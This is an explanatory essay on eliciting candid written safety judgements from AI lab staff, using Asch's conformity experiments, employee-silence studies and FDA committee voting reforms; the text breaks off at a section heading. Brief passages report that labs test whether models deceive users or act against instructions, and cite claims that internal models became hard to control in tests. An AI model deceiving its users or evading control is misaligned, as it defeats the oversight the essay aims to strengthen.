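# Private Written Answers After Open Discussion: Eliciting Candid Safety Assessments from AI Lab Staff

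## What Asch's written-answer experiment found

Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state their judgements. In one of its simplest forms, a group discusses a question openly, and then each member writes down an answer privately. The answers are private because people may hold back in front of colleagues, or agree aloud with a view they doubt. A company about to release a new artificial intelligence (AI) model can use this procedure to get its staff's honest view of how much harm the model could cause. The company needs that view because its staff know the model better than almost anyone outside does.

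The best-known evidence that writing changes what people report comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the early 1950s studied how American college students behaved when everyone around them gave a wrong answer. Most accounts of his work concern students who answered aloud. In a much smaller variant, the student heard the others but wrote his own answer, and he went along with the group far less often. The details matter to anyone who wants to copy that variant inside a company, because it was small and later research only partly agrees with it.

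### The line-judging experiment

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the full procedure. A group of male students sat in two rows in a classroom, and the experimenter told them to judge the length of lines. He put up two cards, one with a single line, the standard, and the other with three numbered lines, one of which matched the standard. Each student in turn called out the number of the matching line. There were 18 comparisons, and a session took about 20 minutes.

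There were usually seven to nine students, and all but one were confederates who had rehearsed their answers with the experimenter. The one real participant did not know this. The confederates left him the next-to-last seat, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn.

The confederates gave the right answer on six of the 18 comparisons. Two of these came first, to make the group look trustworthy. On the other 12, called the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They put no other pressure on the participant. Asch had told them to speak clearly, but not to argue, not to look directly at the participant and not to act surprised at his answers. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment.

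The 123 participants gave wrong answers on an average of 4.4 of the 12 critical trials (36.8%). Asch also tested a control group of 37 students, who wrote down their judgements without knowing their neighbours' answers. They erred 0.7% of the time, and 35 made no mistakes. The lines were easy to judge, so the errors in the main experiment came from hearing the group's answers.

Participants varied widely around the average. Twenty-nine never erred, six followed the group on all 12 critical trials, and the rest fell in between. Nearly two thirds of all the critical answers were correct. Asch stressed this, but later retellings tend to play it down, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies. For a company, the spread matters as much as the average, because a private answer can only add something when someone would otherwise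 have gone along with the group, and a quarter of Asch's participants never went along.

At one of the three colleges where Asch ran his experiments, the confederates were often acquaintances of the participant and sometimes friends. Asch thought the participants there felt the conflict most deeply, yet their error rate (33.4%) did not differ significantly from the rates at the other two colleges.

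### Writing the answer instead of saying it

The written variant is Experiment 4 in the monograph. Asch needed a pretext for treating one student differently, so he arranged for the participant to arrive late. The experimenter gave a plausible reason why the latecomer could not join the group calling out answers, offered him the usual next-to-last seat and asked him to write down his estimates. The experimenter also said he was interested in the timing of the judgements and would signal each person's turn with a metronome, and he asked the latecomer to wait for his own turn before writing. The participant therefore heard the same wrong answers, about the same lines and in the same order, as participants in the main experiment.

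Fourteen students took part. Five made no errors, four made one, one made two, three made three, and one made six. Together they made 21 errors in 168 critical answers, or 12.5%.

| Condition | Participants | Heard the group? | How they answered | Errors on critical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 123 | Yes | Aloud | 36.8% |
| Written variant | 14 | Yes | In writing | 12.5% |
| Control group | 37 | No | In writing | 0.7% |

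The error rate fell by about two thirds, from 36.8% to 12.5%, when participants wrote their answers. That was still roughly 18 times the rate in the control group, whose members also wrote their answers but had not heard anyone else's.

Participants who wrote their answers also made milder errors. On half of the critical trials, the confederates chose the worst of the three lines. In the main experiment, 81% of participants' errors on those trials matched the group's choice, and the rest were the less wrong of the two incorrect lines. Participants who wrote their answers made ten errors on such trials and chose the less wrong line every time.

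Asch wrote that 14 students were too few to establish a conclusive statistical difference from the main experiment, although he thought the data left little doubt. The counts he printed suggest that he was being cautious. Thirteen of the 14 writers made three errors or fewer, compared with 64 of the 123 who spoke aloud, and an exact test shows that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A rough 95% confidence interval from the same counts puts the error rate for writers between 4% and 21%, so writing may have removed anywhere from fewer than half of the errors to almost nine tenths of them.

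A larger sample would not solve another problem. Unlike the other participants, the writer arrived late, had a separate task, and was not a full member of the group calling out answers. Some of the fall in errors may be due to his being an outsider, and Asch ran no version that would separate this effect from the effect of writing the answers. Staff who discuss a question with their colleagues and then write an answer remain members of the group throughout.

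Experiment 4 tested privacy from peers, not anonymity. The confederates did not hear what the participant wrote, but the experimenter almost certainly knew whose answers were whose, since only one person in the room was writing and Asch reports each writer's errors and interview responses. All but one of the participants assumed that the experimenter would compare their written estimates with the group's answers, though they said this had made no difference to them. Asch gave this little weight because, in his experience, participants badly underestimated how much helpful circumstances had contributed to their independence. A company should be equally wary of staff who say they would have written the same thing under any conditions. Asch concluded that the written judgements were "not private in the full sense" and suggested a further experiment with more complete privacy.

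### Two kinds of influence, three levels of secrecy

Psychologists usually explain why writing answers down reduced conformity but did not eliminate it by using a distinction that Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955, in a study that built on Asch's. Normative influence means going along with others to be accepted or to avoid punishment. Informational influence means changing one's mind because one treats others' views as evidence. The two often occur together. One of Asch's participants, who had erred ten times, explained that he "felt their answers must be right, and I would be peculiar". The first half of his remark describes informational influence, and the second half describes normative influence.

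Hiding an answer from the group should weaken normative influence, because the group cannot punish an answer it does not see. It should do little against informational influence, because a participant who has come to distrust his own eyes will write the wrong number as readily as he says it. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) attributes to Deutsch and Gerard the prediction that private answers mainly reflect informational influence, while public answers reflect both kinds. The errors that remained in Experiment 4 fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the experimenter would still see what participants wrote.

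The distinction matters in practice when the question is hard, as questions about the risk of a new AI model are. Colleagues may know things that a person does not, so changing one's mind after listening to them can be sensible. Someone whose private answer agrees with the meeting's conclusion may have been persuaded rather than afraid to disagree. But keeping answers private cannot show whether the discussion worked or misled everybody in the same direction.

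People often use the words for secrecy loosely, and staff who are deciding how frank to be need to know exactly what a company is offering. In an exercise of this kind the collector is the person or body that receives the answers and controls access to them. There are three ordinary levels:

- A **private** answer is one that colleagues do not see. The collector may still know who gave it.
- A **confidential** answer is one whose author the collector knows but promises not to name.
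- An **anonymous** answer is one that nobody, including the collector, can link to its author.

Participants in Asch's experiment who wrote their answers did so privately, but it is not clear that they had been promised confidentiality when they wrote them, since Asch describes giving that assurance only in the interview after a session. A company that asks staff to write to its head of safety, with their names attached and no promise of confidentiality, creates fairly similar conditions, except that the head of safety may influence their careers.

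### How well the findings have held up

The group's effect on spoken answers is among the more thoroughly replicated results in psychology. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants, using Asch's line task or a close variant. On average, participants conformed on 29% of the critical trials, and on 25% in strict replications of the 1956 design. Both figures are lower than Asch's own. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and across countries it was higher where people valued the group more relative to the individual. Among the American studies, conformity was also higher when the lines were harder to tell apart, which suggests that people may conform more on uncertain questions.

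More recent work has found error rates close to the original. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested 210 people at the University of Bern, each in a room with five confederates, and analysed results from 202. Participants who were not rewarded for accuracy erred on 33% of the critical trials. The error rate was lower, at 25%, in a second, randomly chosen group who were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Franzen and Mader also cite a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina with an error rate of 35%.

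Larger stakes would not necessarily reduce conformity further. In 1996, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman found that rewarding accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones, as Franzen and Mader recount. This makes sense if people rely more on others when they badly want to be right but can't tell the answer on their own. A release decision is both important and difficult, so staff may go along with the group because they take the decision seriously.

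Franzen and Mader then asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. On each question, the confederates all said yes in front of some participants and all said no in front of the others. When the confederates favoured more power for trade unions, 72% of participants did too; when the confederates opposed it, 29% of participants favoured it. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This is closer to a company's situation than line-judging is, since nobody could check the answers by measuring. However, the gap is between two groups pushed in opposite directions, and no third group answered without hearing anyone else. There was also no written condition, so we cannot tell whether participants had changed their minds or only their replies.

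In 1955 Richard Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of those who answered on their own, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of those who had first learned that others agreed. Franzen and Mader describe the answers as anonymous but caution that the groups were small (40 and 50 people). If the result is sound, opinions can shift a lot even when nobody in the group can hold a dissenter to account.

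The evidence that hiding answers from the group reduces conformity is much weaker than the evidence for conformity in general. Bond and Smith expected less conformity in experiments where the majority would not learn the participant's answer, but they found no significant difference across all 133 experiments, only 14 of which used hidden answers. When they included only studies with Asch's 1956 lines and removed four outlying results, hidden answers were associated with less conformity. This is weak support because the effect appeared only after those exclusions.

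Nine years later Bond returned to the question with 125 experiments, most of them the same ones, and found effects of broadly similar size for public and private answers. Fifteen of the experiments used private answers, but the participant sat face to face with the group, as Asch's did, in only four of those. In the other eleven, the participants sat in separate booths and received false reports of the others' answers.

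These comparisons do not overturn Experiment 4, because they set one team's study against another's, and the studies differed in many ways besides secrecy, some of which no published report would mention. Experiments that compare public and private answers within a single study are better evidence. Bond cites earlier ones, including a 1985 study by Chester Insko and colleagues, in which people conformed more when they answered publicly. Still, if writing reliably removed two thirds of all conformity, the combined data should show some clear sign of it. Privacy from peers probably reduces conformity, at least where people conform for fear of standing out, but nobody knows by how much. The two-thirds figure comes from 14 students judging lines, so a company should not use it to predict what its own staff will do.

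### How a lab decides on a release

The companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called labs, follow broadly similar steps when deciding whether to release one. Staff first test whether the model could help someone do serious damage, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or acts against its instructions. Outside testers sometimes take part. A team then writes a risk report, which compares the test results with the limits in the company's safety policy and describes the safeguards. Finally, a few senior people read the report and decide, without a staff vote, whether to approve the release, delay it or attach conditions. Some labs follow similar steps before letting their own staff use a model widely.

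A release risk assessment is a lab's judgement of how likely a model is to cause serious harm if the lab releases it or uses it internally. Test results inform that judgement but rarely settle it. Somebody has to decide whether a worrying result was a fluke, whether the tests were hard enough, and whether a safeguard that held for two weeks will hold for a year. Staff give their views on these questions in meetings, in comments on drafts and in conversations with managers, nearly always under their own names and often after hearing what more senior colleagues think.

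The compliance gap is the difference between what a person says in front of others and what the same person answers privately. Asch's experiments allowed a rough estimate of this gap by comparing participants who spoke their answers with those who wrote them, and everyone could see which line was correct. A lab assessing risk has no obviously correct answer to check against, but it can still ask its staff whether the views they would write down privately differ from what they say before sign-off.

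## Finding out what keeps AI lab staff quiet

An engineer who doubts that a model is ready may say nothing because she does not want to annoy her team, or because she thinks her bosses have already made up their minds. Answering privately in writing would let her avoid annoying her team, but it would give her no reason to think anyone will act on her answer. A lab therefore needs some idea of why its staff keep quiet before it decides how to ask for their views.

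Five causes are worth separating, although one person may have several of them at once.

| Cause of silence | Would hiding the answer from colleagues help? | What else staff would need |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection by peers | Yes | Results that do not let colleagues guess who wrote what |
| Retaliation by superiors | Only if superiors cannot see who wrote it either | A collector with no power over their careers, or anonymity |
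| Loss of pay or equity | Partly | Nothing fully removes a shareholder's interest in the release |
| Belief that speaking changes nothing | No | A reason to think that the people deciding will read the answers and respond |
| Duties of secrecy | Only if the collector may know what colleagues may not | Written permission to tell the collector |

### Reasons employees give

Most research on this subject comes from ordinary companies. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other fields who were also taking part-time business classes at a large American university. They asked the employees whether they felt comfortable raising problems with their bosses, whether they could remember times when they had felt unable to, and what had stopped them. Thirty-four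 of the 40 (85%) remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

The 85% figure is a poor estimate for workers in general, because the participants had volunteered for a study about when people speak up at work, and holding back once in several years was enough to be counted. Their reasons for holding back are more useful to a lab than the rate.

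Many of the reasons were social. Thirty percent of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on. Milliken and colleagues argue that these fears are connected, because someone with a bad label loses colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do the job well. Hiding answers helps most with these fears, since colleagues cannot label someone for an answer they never see. It helps less with the worry about hurting somebody else, which 20% had. A researcher who writes that a safety test was badly designed criticises its designer, who may be embarrassed even if the criticism is anonymous.

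Some participants (22.5%) worried that they might lose their jobs or their chance of promotion in retaliation. Hiding answers from colleagues doesn't protect staff from a manager who can read them. Hiding answers from each person's direct manager isn't enough either. In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) interviewed 89 people at a large technology company about what shaped their beliefs on speaking up. The interviewees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. At a lab, those leaders may include the people who approve releases.

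AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, which gives employees a reason to stay quiet that is not among the eight types Milliken and colleagues list. The shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, only after a certain period of service, so an employee may fear that the lab will retaliate by dismissing her before then. An anonymous answer would protect her from that. She may also fear that delaying a model will make everyone's shares worth less. Anonymity doesn't address this second fear, because the loss depends on what the lab decides, not on who advised it. One answer among a hundred will rarely change the decision, so each person's temptation to understate the risks may be small. But it biases most shareholders' answers in the same direction, so averaging them will not cancel it out.

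A quarter of the participants thought speaking up would make no difference. A private form may even make speaking up less effective, because managers can ignore an unsigned comment more easily than a colleague who keeps raising the point in meetings.

Secrecy differs from the other causes because an employee may be willing to speak but not allowed to. Labs limit who may know about unreleased models and security weaknesses, even among their own staff. Someone may stay quiet in a meeting because some of the people there are not allowed to hear about the test result that worries him. He could write it down for a collector who has the right access. If the collector lacks that access, an anonymous answer would still break the lab's rules, though the breach would be harder to trace. The lab can remove this obstacle by telling staff in advance what they may disclose and to whom.

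### Silence without a particular threat

People may also keep quiet when nobody has threatened them and they can't name anything they fear. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied employees' unspoken beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used a survey to test whether the same beliefs existed more widely, and in two further studies they developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The beliefs helped predict silence even after accounting for other known factors.

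The website Agility Visual summarises the five beliefs with an example of each: people should not raise a problem unless they have solid data or a solution; criticising a process will offend whoever created it; nobody should embarrass the boss in front of the group; nobody should raise problems with the boss while more senior people are listening; and speaking up harms a career. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's finding that reluctance to speak up can feel like "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

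Private answers deal with some of these rules better than others. Staff who answer privately do not risk embarrassing a boss in front of the group. But a researcher who believes she needs solid data before raising a concern will probably apply the same standard when she writes. This is a serious problem before a release, when many of the concerns staff could raise are suspicions they have not had time to test. If a lab asks only whether they have found a problem, many will truthfully say no.

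Managers contribute to silence too. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed a theory of why whole organisations go quiet. In a shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, they attribute the silence to managers' fear of negative feedback and their rarely stated beliefs, such as that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They expect silence to be more common in companies with many layers of rank. This is a theory, not a set of measurements, but two of its points are useful to a lab.

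Staff can overestimate the danger of speaking up. If someone objects to a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the objection was the cause, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. So even a lab that has never punished anyone can still have staff who are afraid to speak. Asking them directly may not work. Morrison and Milliken warn that employees may filter out bad news even when managers request it, and that trust is very hard to restore once lost. They recommend that companies offer a formal way to speak up anonymously.

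### What is known about staff at AI labs

The evidence from the labs themselves is recent and mostly journalism. In November 2026, Mills reported on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the Axios article *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that they had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

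In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security work. These replies leave open whether staff feel able to object.

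We can't tell much from the number of sources about how common these views are, since the two companies employ thousands of people and those who talk to journalists are not a random sample. Some of the sources were also outside the companies. The sources described debates, so at least some staff are voicing their concerns internally. The report's best evidence about why staff stay quiet is the complaint that executives are out of touch, because people who believe that have less reason to think a warning will change anything.

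Two resignations in 2026 also drew attention to the labs. One was by Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and left in February. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes his claim that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". These pressures could come from managers, colleagues or competition with other labs, and each would need a different remedy.

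On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post by paddo (2026), he also claimed that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". If he is right, there is a compliance gap at the top of the labs as well as among junior staff. But this is one former employee's impression, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, another Axios report, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

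Coxon's departure illustrates the problem with equity. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI. But people who resign have accepted a loss that most of their colleagues have not, so their reasons for speaking are weak evidence of why others stay silent.

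The only widely reported figure on AI workers' silence comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting.

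That report's headline calls these safety concerns, but the survey question is broader. A developer who kept quiet about an exaggerated accuracy figure in a sales presentation would count towards the 82%. The question also counts only people who kept quiet because speaking up felt risky, not those who only thought it was pointless. The survey therefore cannot show how common fear is compared with other causes. Of the respondents, 72% said they would support some kind of pause in AI capabilities, so the survey may have attracted people who were already worried.

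Anyone applying the 82% to a lab should first find out how many people answered, how the agency recruited them and how many worked at companies that train the most capable models. "AI workers" could include many people who build ordinary software with AI in it. A marketing agency also benefits from a striking number even if its sample is poor. At most, the survey is a reason to ask a lab's own staff about blacklisting and equity.

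### How a lab differs from Asch's room

Asch's participants could see the right answer, so those who went along with the group were usually contradicting what they saw. Lab staff can't be as certain about whether a model will cause harm. A researcher who says nothing in a meeting may be hiding a firm view or may not have one. If she then writes "I don't know" in private, the lab should not treat her answer as a warning she held back in the meeting.

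Asch's groups were mostly strangers, which may matter less than it seems, since participants erred about as often at the college where many knew the confederates. But a participant did not need the other students' help the following week, whereas a safety researcher needs colleagues to share data, review her work and run her tests. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed worried about losing this kind of cooperation.

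The students were also equals, whereas a release meeting may include a chief scientist, several managers and a new hire. In Milliken and colleagues' study, 32.5% of the employees said that their own lack of experience, tenure or rank had contributed to their silence. Differences in rank make it harder to separate the two kinds of influence, because a junior employee may defer to a senior one out of fear or because the senior one probably knows more.

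After an Asch session, a participant who had disagreed with everyone could leave and forget about it. An employee who objects to a release will see the same people at the next one, and may by then have a reputation for objecting. But the longer relationship can also help the lab, because staff can learn from experience that objecting was safe and that somebody acted on it.

Perhaps the largest difference is that Asch's experimenter gained nothing from a wrong answer. An employer pays its staff, decides on their promotions and usually makes money from the release it is asking them about. Asch's subjects who wrote their answers said they did not mind the experimenter checking them against the group's, but a lab cannot expect its staff not to mind when their employer does the same.

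Not all of these differences make candor harder in a lab. Asch's participant faced a unanimous group, whereas an employee with doubts often knows of colleagues who share them. In Milliken and colleagues' study, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet suggested that others at work knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

### When staff may feel pressed to sound worried

Staff may either understate or overstate risk in meetings. Labs earn money from releases, and nobody likes to delay a colleague's project, so staff have reasons to play risk down. But Asch's participants went along with whatever the group said, and at some labs the group says that AI is extremely dangerous, so staff there may sound less worried in private.

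Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. Such views are common in the industry. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, report that nearly 1,400 AI company employees urged the American government in an open letter in July to regulate AI and slow its progress.

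A junior employee at Anthropic who thinks these fears are exaggerated would be disagreeing with the chief executive and a senior safety researcher. TechSpot reported that Coxon said senior staff were more concerned than junior staff. But that employee might be quite typical of the wider field. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that they were not concerned about this threat.

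The pressure may also differ between labs. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well but felt locked in a race. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' claim that the labs exaggerate the dangers of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. If the critics are right, employees with shares have some financial reason to sound alarmed about how powerful their models are, as well as a reason to keep quiet.

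None of this shows that anyone at a lab has exaggerated a worry. According to paddo, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the public agreement with Coxon a preference cascade, meaning that people revealed what they already believed once others had done so. Some of them may instead have gone along with a view because respected colleagues had endorsed it, and their public statements would look much the same.

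The pressure probably depends on what staff are talking about. An employee risks little by saying that AI might kill everyone within ten years when the chief executive says similar things. But if she says that next week's release should wait because a colleague's tests were too weak, she contradicts particular people and delays a product. Hubinger separated the two subjects in his own posts. Gold and colleagues recount that, shortly after giving his estimate, he added that Anthropic acknowledges the concern in its risk report but thinks present AI has little chance of gaining that much power. These positions are consistent, so an employee could feel pressed to sound worried about AI in general and reassuring about the model she is working on. The staff who told Axios that executives were out of touch may have been describing something like this.

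A lab should not decide in advance which private answers count as candid. If staff sound less worried on paper than they did in the meeting, the lab learns as much as if they had sounded more worried. The lab should also compare their public and private views of the same model, because if what they say about AI in general differs from what they say about one release, they may just be answering different questions.

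### Asking staff why they hold back

The simplest way to find out which causes matter at a particular lab is to ask some of its staff before designing the main exercise. The interviews by Milliken and colleagues are a reasonable model because they covered specific occasions, which gives people less room to answer with a general opinion about the company's culture. A lab could ask each person to describe the last time they left something unsaid about a model's risks and what stopped them. The interviewer should also ask about times when the person sounded more worried than they were, because people may not think of that as holding back.

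Milliken and colleagues asked participants whether their co-workers were uncomfortable about the same issues, and why they thought so. These questions are worth copying because some people will describe a colleague's fear more readily than their own. But the interviewer should keep the answers separate from first-hand accounts, since several people may be repeating the same story about somebody who missed a promotion.

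People who are afraid to discuss a model's risks may also be afraid to explain why. Two of the 40 participants asked not to be recorded, even though the researchers were academics who had promised confidentiality and had no connection with the employers' decisions. A manager asking the same questions would presumably hear less. A lab could have an outsider conduct the interviews and report only how often each cause came up. It could also include people who left recently, since they no longer depend on their managers, though some may still own shares, have secrecy obligations or bear a grudge.

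## Choosing whether to ask before or after the open discussion

Once a lab has some idea of why its staff hold back, it has to decide whether to collect their private answers before the release meeting, after it, or both.

| When staff answer privately | What the lab learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Before only | What each person thinks before hearing the meeting | Whether facts raised in the meeting would have changed their minds |
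| After only | What they think after the meeting, and whether it differs from what they said there | What they thought when they walked in |
| Before and after | Both of the above, and how far their private views moved | Whether they moved towards the truth |

In Asch's written variant, participants wrote their answers after hearing the others answer aloud, which weakens normative influence but leaves informational influence in place. If a chief scientist tells the meeting that the risk is 1% and everyone then privately writes 2%, the lab can't tell whether the chief scientist changed their minds or they already thought so. Asch could tell by comparing answers with those of his control group. His writers also never gave an answer aloud, whereas most lab staff will have spoken in the meeting before they write.

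Asking only before the discussion gives the lab independent views, but people may know only some of the relevant facts. Asking both before and after gives it independent views and better-informed ones, but takes more of everyone's time, and the first answer may affect what people say later.

### What happens when people write an answer first

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced the distinction between these two kinds of influence and also tested whether writing an answer first changes what people say later. Deutsch and Gerard gave Asch's line task to 101 psychology students at New York University. Each student judged 36 sets of lines, half of them from memory, and the rest of the group gave a wrong answer on 24 of the sets.

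In the face-to-face condition, the student sat with three confederates and everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous condition, four real participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. The experimenters told each participant that he or she was Subject No. 3, and lights on each panel showed fake answers that appeared to come from the other three.

Some students wrote down their own judgement before they learned the group's answer, and then answered aloud or by button as usual. Some of them wrote on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, and others on a signed sheet that they handed to the experimenter. A few wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy with a plastic cover that erases the writing when lifted, and wiped it after each judgement. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students repeated the group's error. Each average comes from 11 to 15 students.

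| What students did before learning the group's answers | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an erasable pad | – | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Wrote nothing, but could win a prize as a group | – | 12.47 |

Among students who wrote nothing first, those in the anonymous condition made about a sixth fewer errors than those who sat face to face. Writing on paper first reduced errors much more, by 64% to 77%. However, many students in the anonymous condition did not realise that the others couldn't identify them, and Deutsch and Gerard thought anonymity would have had a stronger effect if they had made this clear.

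If a lab always gets staff to commit themselves in writing before a release meeting, an employee who has already signed a figure may defend it even when colleagues have better evidence and she ought to change it. Students in the experiment rarely faced this problem, because the group was wrong on every trial that counted and those who stuck to their first answer were nearly always right to do so.

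The erasable pad may be a reasonable compromise. Students who used it made about a third fewer errors than those who wrote nothing, even though nobody else would see their writing. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that the pad stopped students from misremembering their first thoughts. They also suspected that students treated unsigned sheets as if others could see them, because the writing was permanent. Staff could privately note their first estimates in the same way, but the lab would then have no record to compare with later answers.

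Students who were anonymous but belonged to a team had the highest error rate. The experimenters told them that, out of twenty groups, the five with the fewest errors would win tickets to a Broadway play. Copying the group's mistakes therefore hurt the team's chances, yet these students made more than twice as many errors as anonymous students who were offered no prize. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while nobody in the comparison group did. Lab staff share a project and often a financial interest in it, so some may feel disloyal writing a dissenting answer even if nobody can trace it.

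Students who started with the harder judgements, made from memory, went along with the group more often over the whole session than those who started with the lines in view. They averaged 5.71 errors, against 4.12. Deutsch and Gerard thought that having given in once made it easier to give in again. Opening a release meeting with its most uncertain question could likewise make staff more likely to go along with the group on later ones.

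### Drug committees that stopped voting in turn

Experts judging whether a product is safe resemble lab staff more closely than students judging lines do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to advise it on its most difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud one after another, explaining their votes as they went. Since then, they have all voted at once, first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes only after the count. The FDA made the change because it worried that early votes were influencing later ones.

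There was some reason to worry that members were swayed by what they heard. In *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) quote a member of a committee considering the side effects of a lung drug in 2003. The member thought everyone's answer should really be no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Chan and Markou studied 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. Unanimous votes became less common after members began voting at the same time instead of in turn. The share of questions on which members agreed unanimously fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjusting for other differences between the meetings, Chan and Markou estimated a smaller fall, to 32%.

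Urfalino and Costa compared only 121 votes, from six committees, and found that unanimity fell from 45% to 36%. But the share of votes with a majority of at least 75%, including unanimous ones, hardly changed (69% before, 71% after). They concluded that most members had agreed because the evidence pointed one way, while a few had followed the majority because they were undecided or did not dare oppose it. If they are right, a lab that introduces private answers should expect to find a few dissenters more often than a hidden majority.

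Newham and Midjord (2021) fitted a statistical model to 10,466 individual votes in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* They defined a herd vote as one the member would have cast the other way had they ignored earlier votes. They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. Members who consider earlier votes will often find that those votes support what they already think. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% against 38%), so a lab might expect the same of people who are new to its release meetings.

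The model assumes that members want to give the correct answer and treat earlier votes as evidence about that answer. It therefore describes informational influence and cannot be used to estimate how many members followed the others to avoid standing out. Newham and Midjord also calculated that voting in turn does the most harm when members have poor information of their own, as they often do when a lab is judging a new AI model.

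The new procedure also seems to have changed the discussion before the vote. Members knew they could no longer wait to see how others voted, which gave them a reason to find out what their colleagues thought beforehand. Chan and Markou used software to measure how varied the discussions were, and found that the variety increased after 2007. Speaking time became more equal, and the proportion of questions that mentioned a fellow member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The more varied discussion accounted for slightly over half of the fall in unanimity. If the same is true of labs, they should tell staff before the meeting that everyone will have to write an answer at the end.

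The committees' advice may also have improved. Of the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, six of 70 were later withdrawn or discontinued for safety or efficacy reasons when members had voted in turn, compared with five of 145 when they had voted at the same time. The committees recommended a similar share of drugs in both periods, so they had not simply become stricter. But with only 11 withdrawals, the difference could be due to chance, and the later drugs had had less time for problems to emerge. All the committees switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years.

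Members had to state their votes for the record a few minutes after casting them privately, which is why Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call the system "secret-public voting." Someone who feared the committee's disapproval would still have faced it. The reform is therefore good evidence about what happens when people cannot copy each other's final answers, but weaker evidence about what they would say if nobody would find out.

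Members could also influence one another before the vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* covers meetings of a heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005 at which at least one member dissented. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. This could happen if the first few speakers set the majority view. A lab can reduce this risk by asking its most senior people to speak last.

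### Seeing other people's numbers and hearing their reasons

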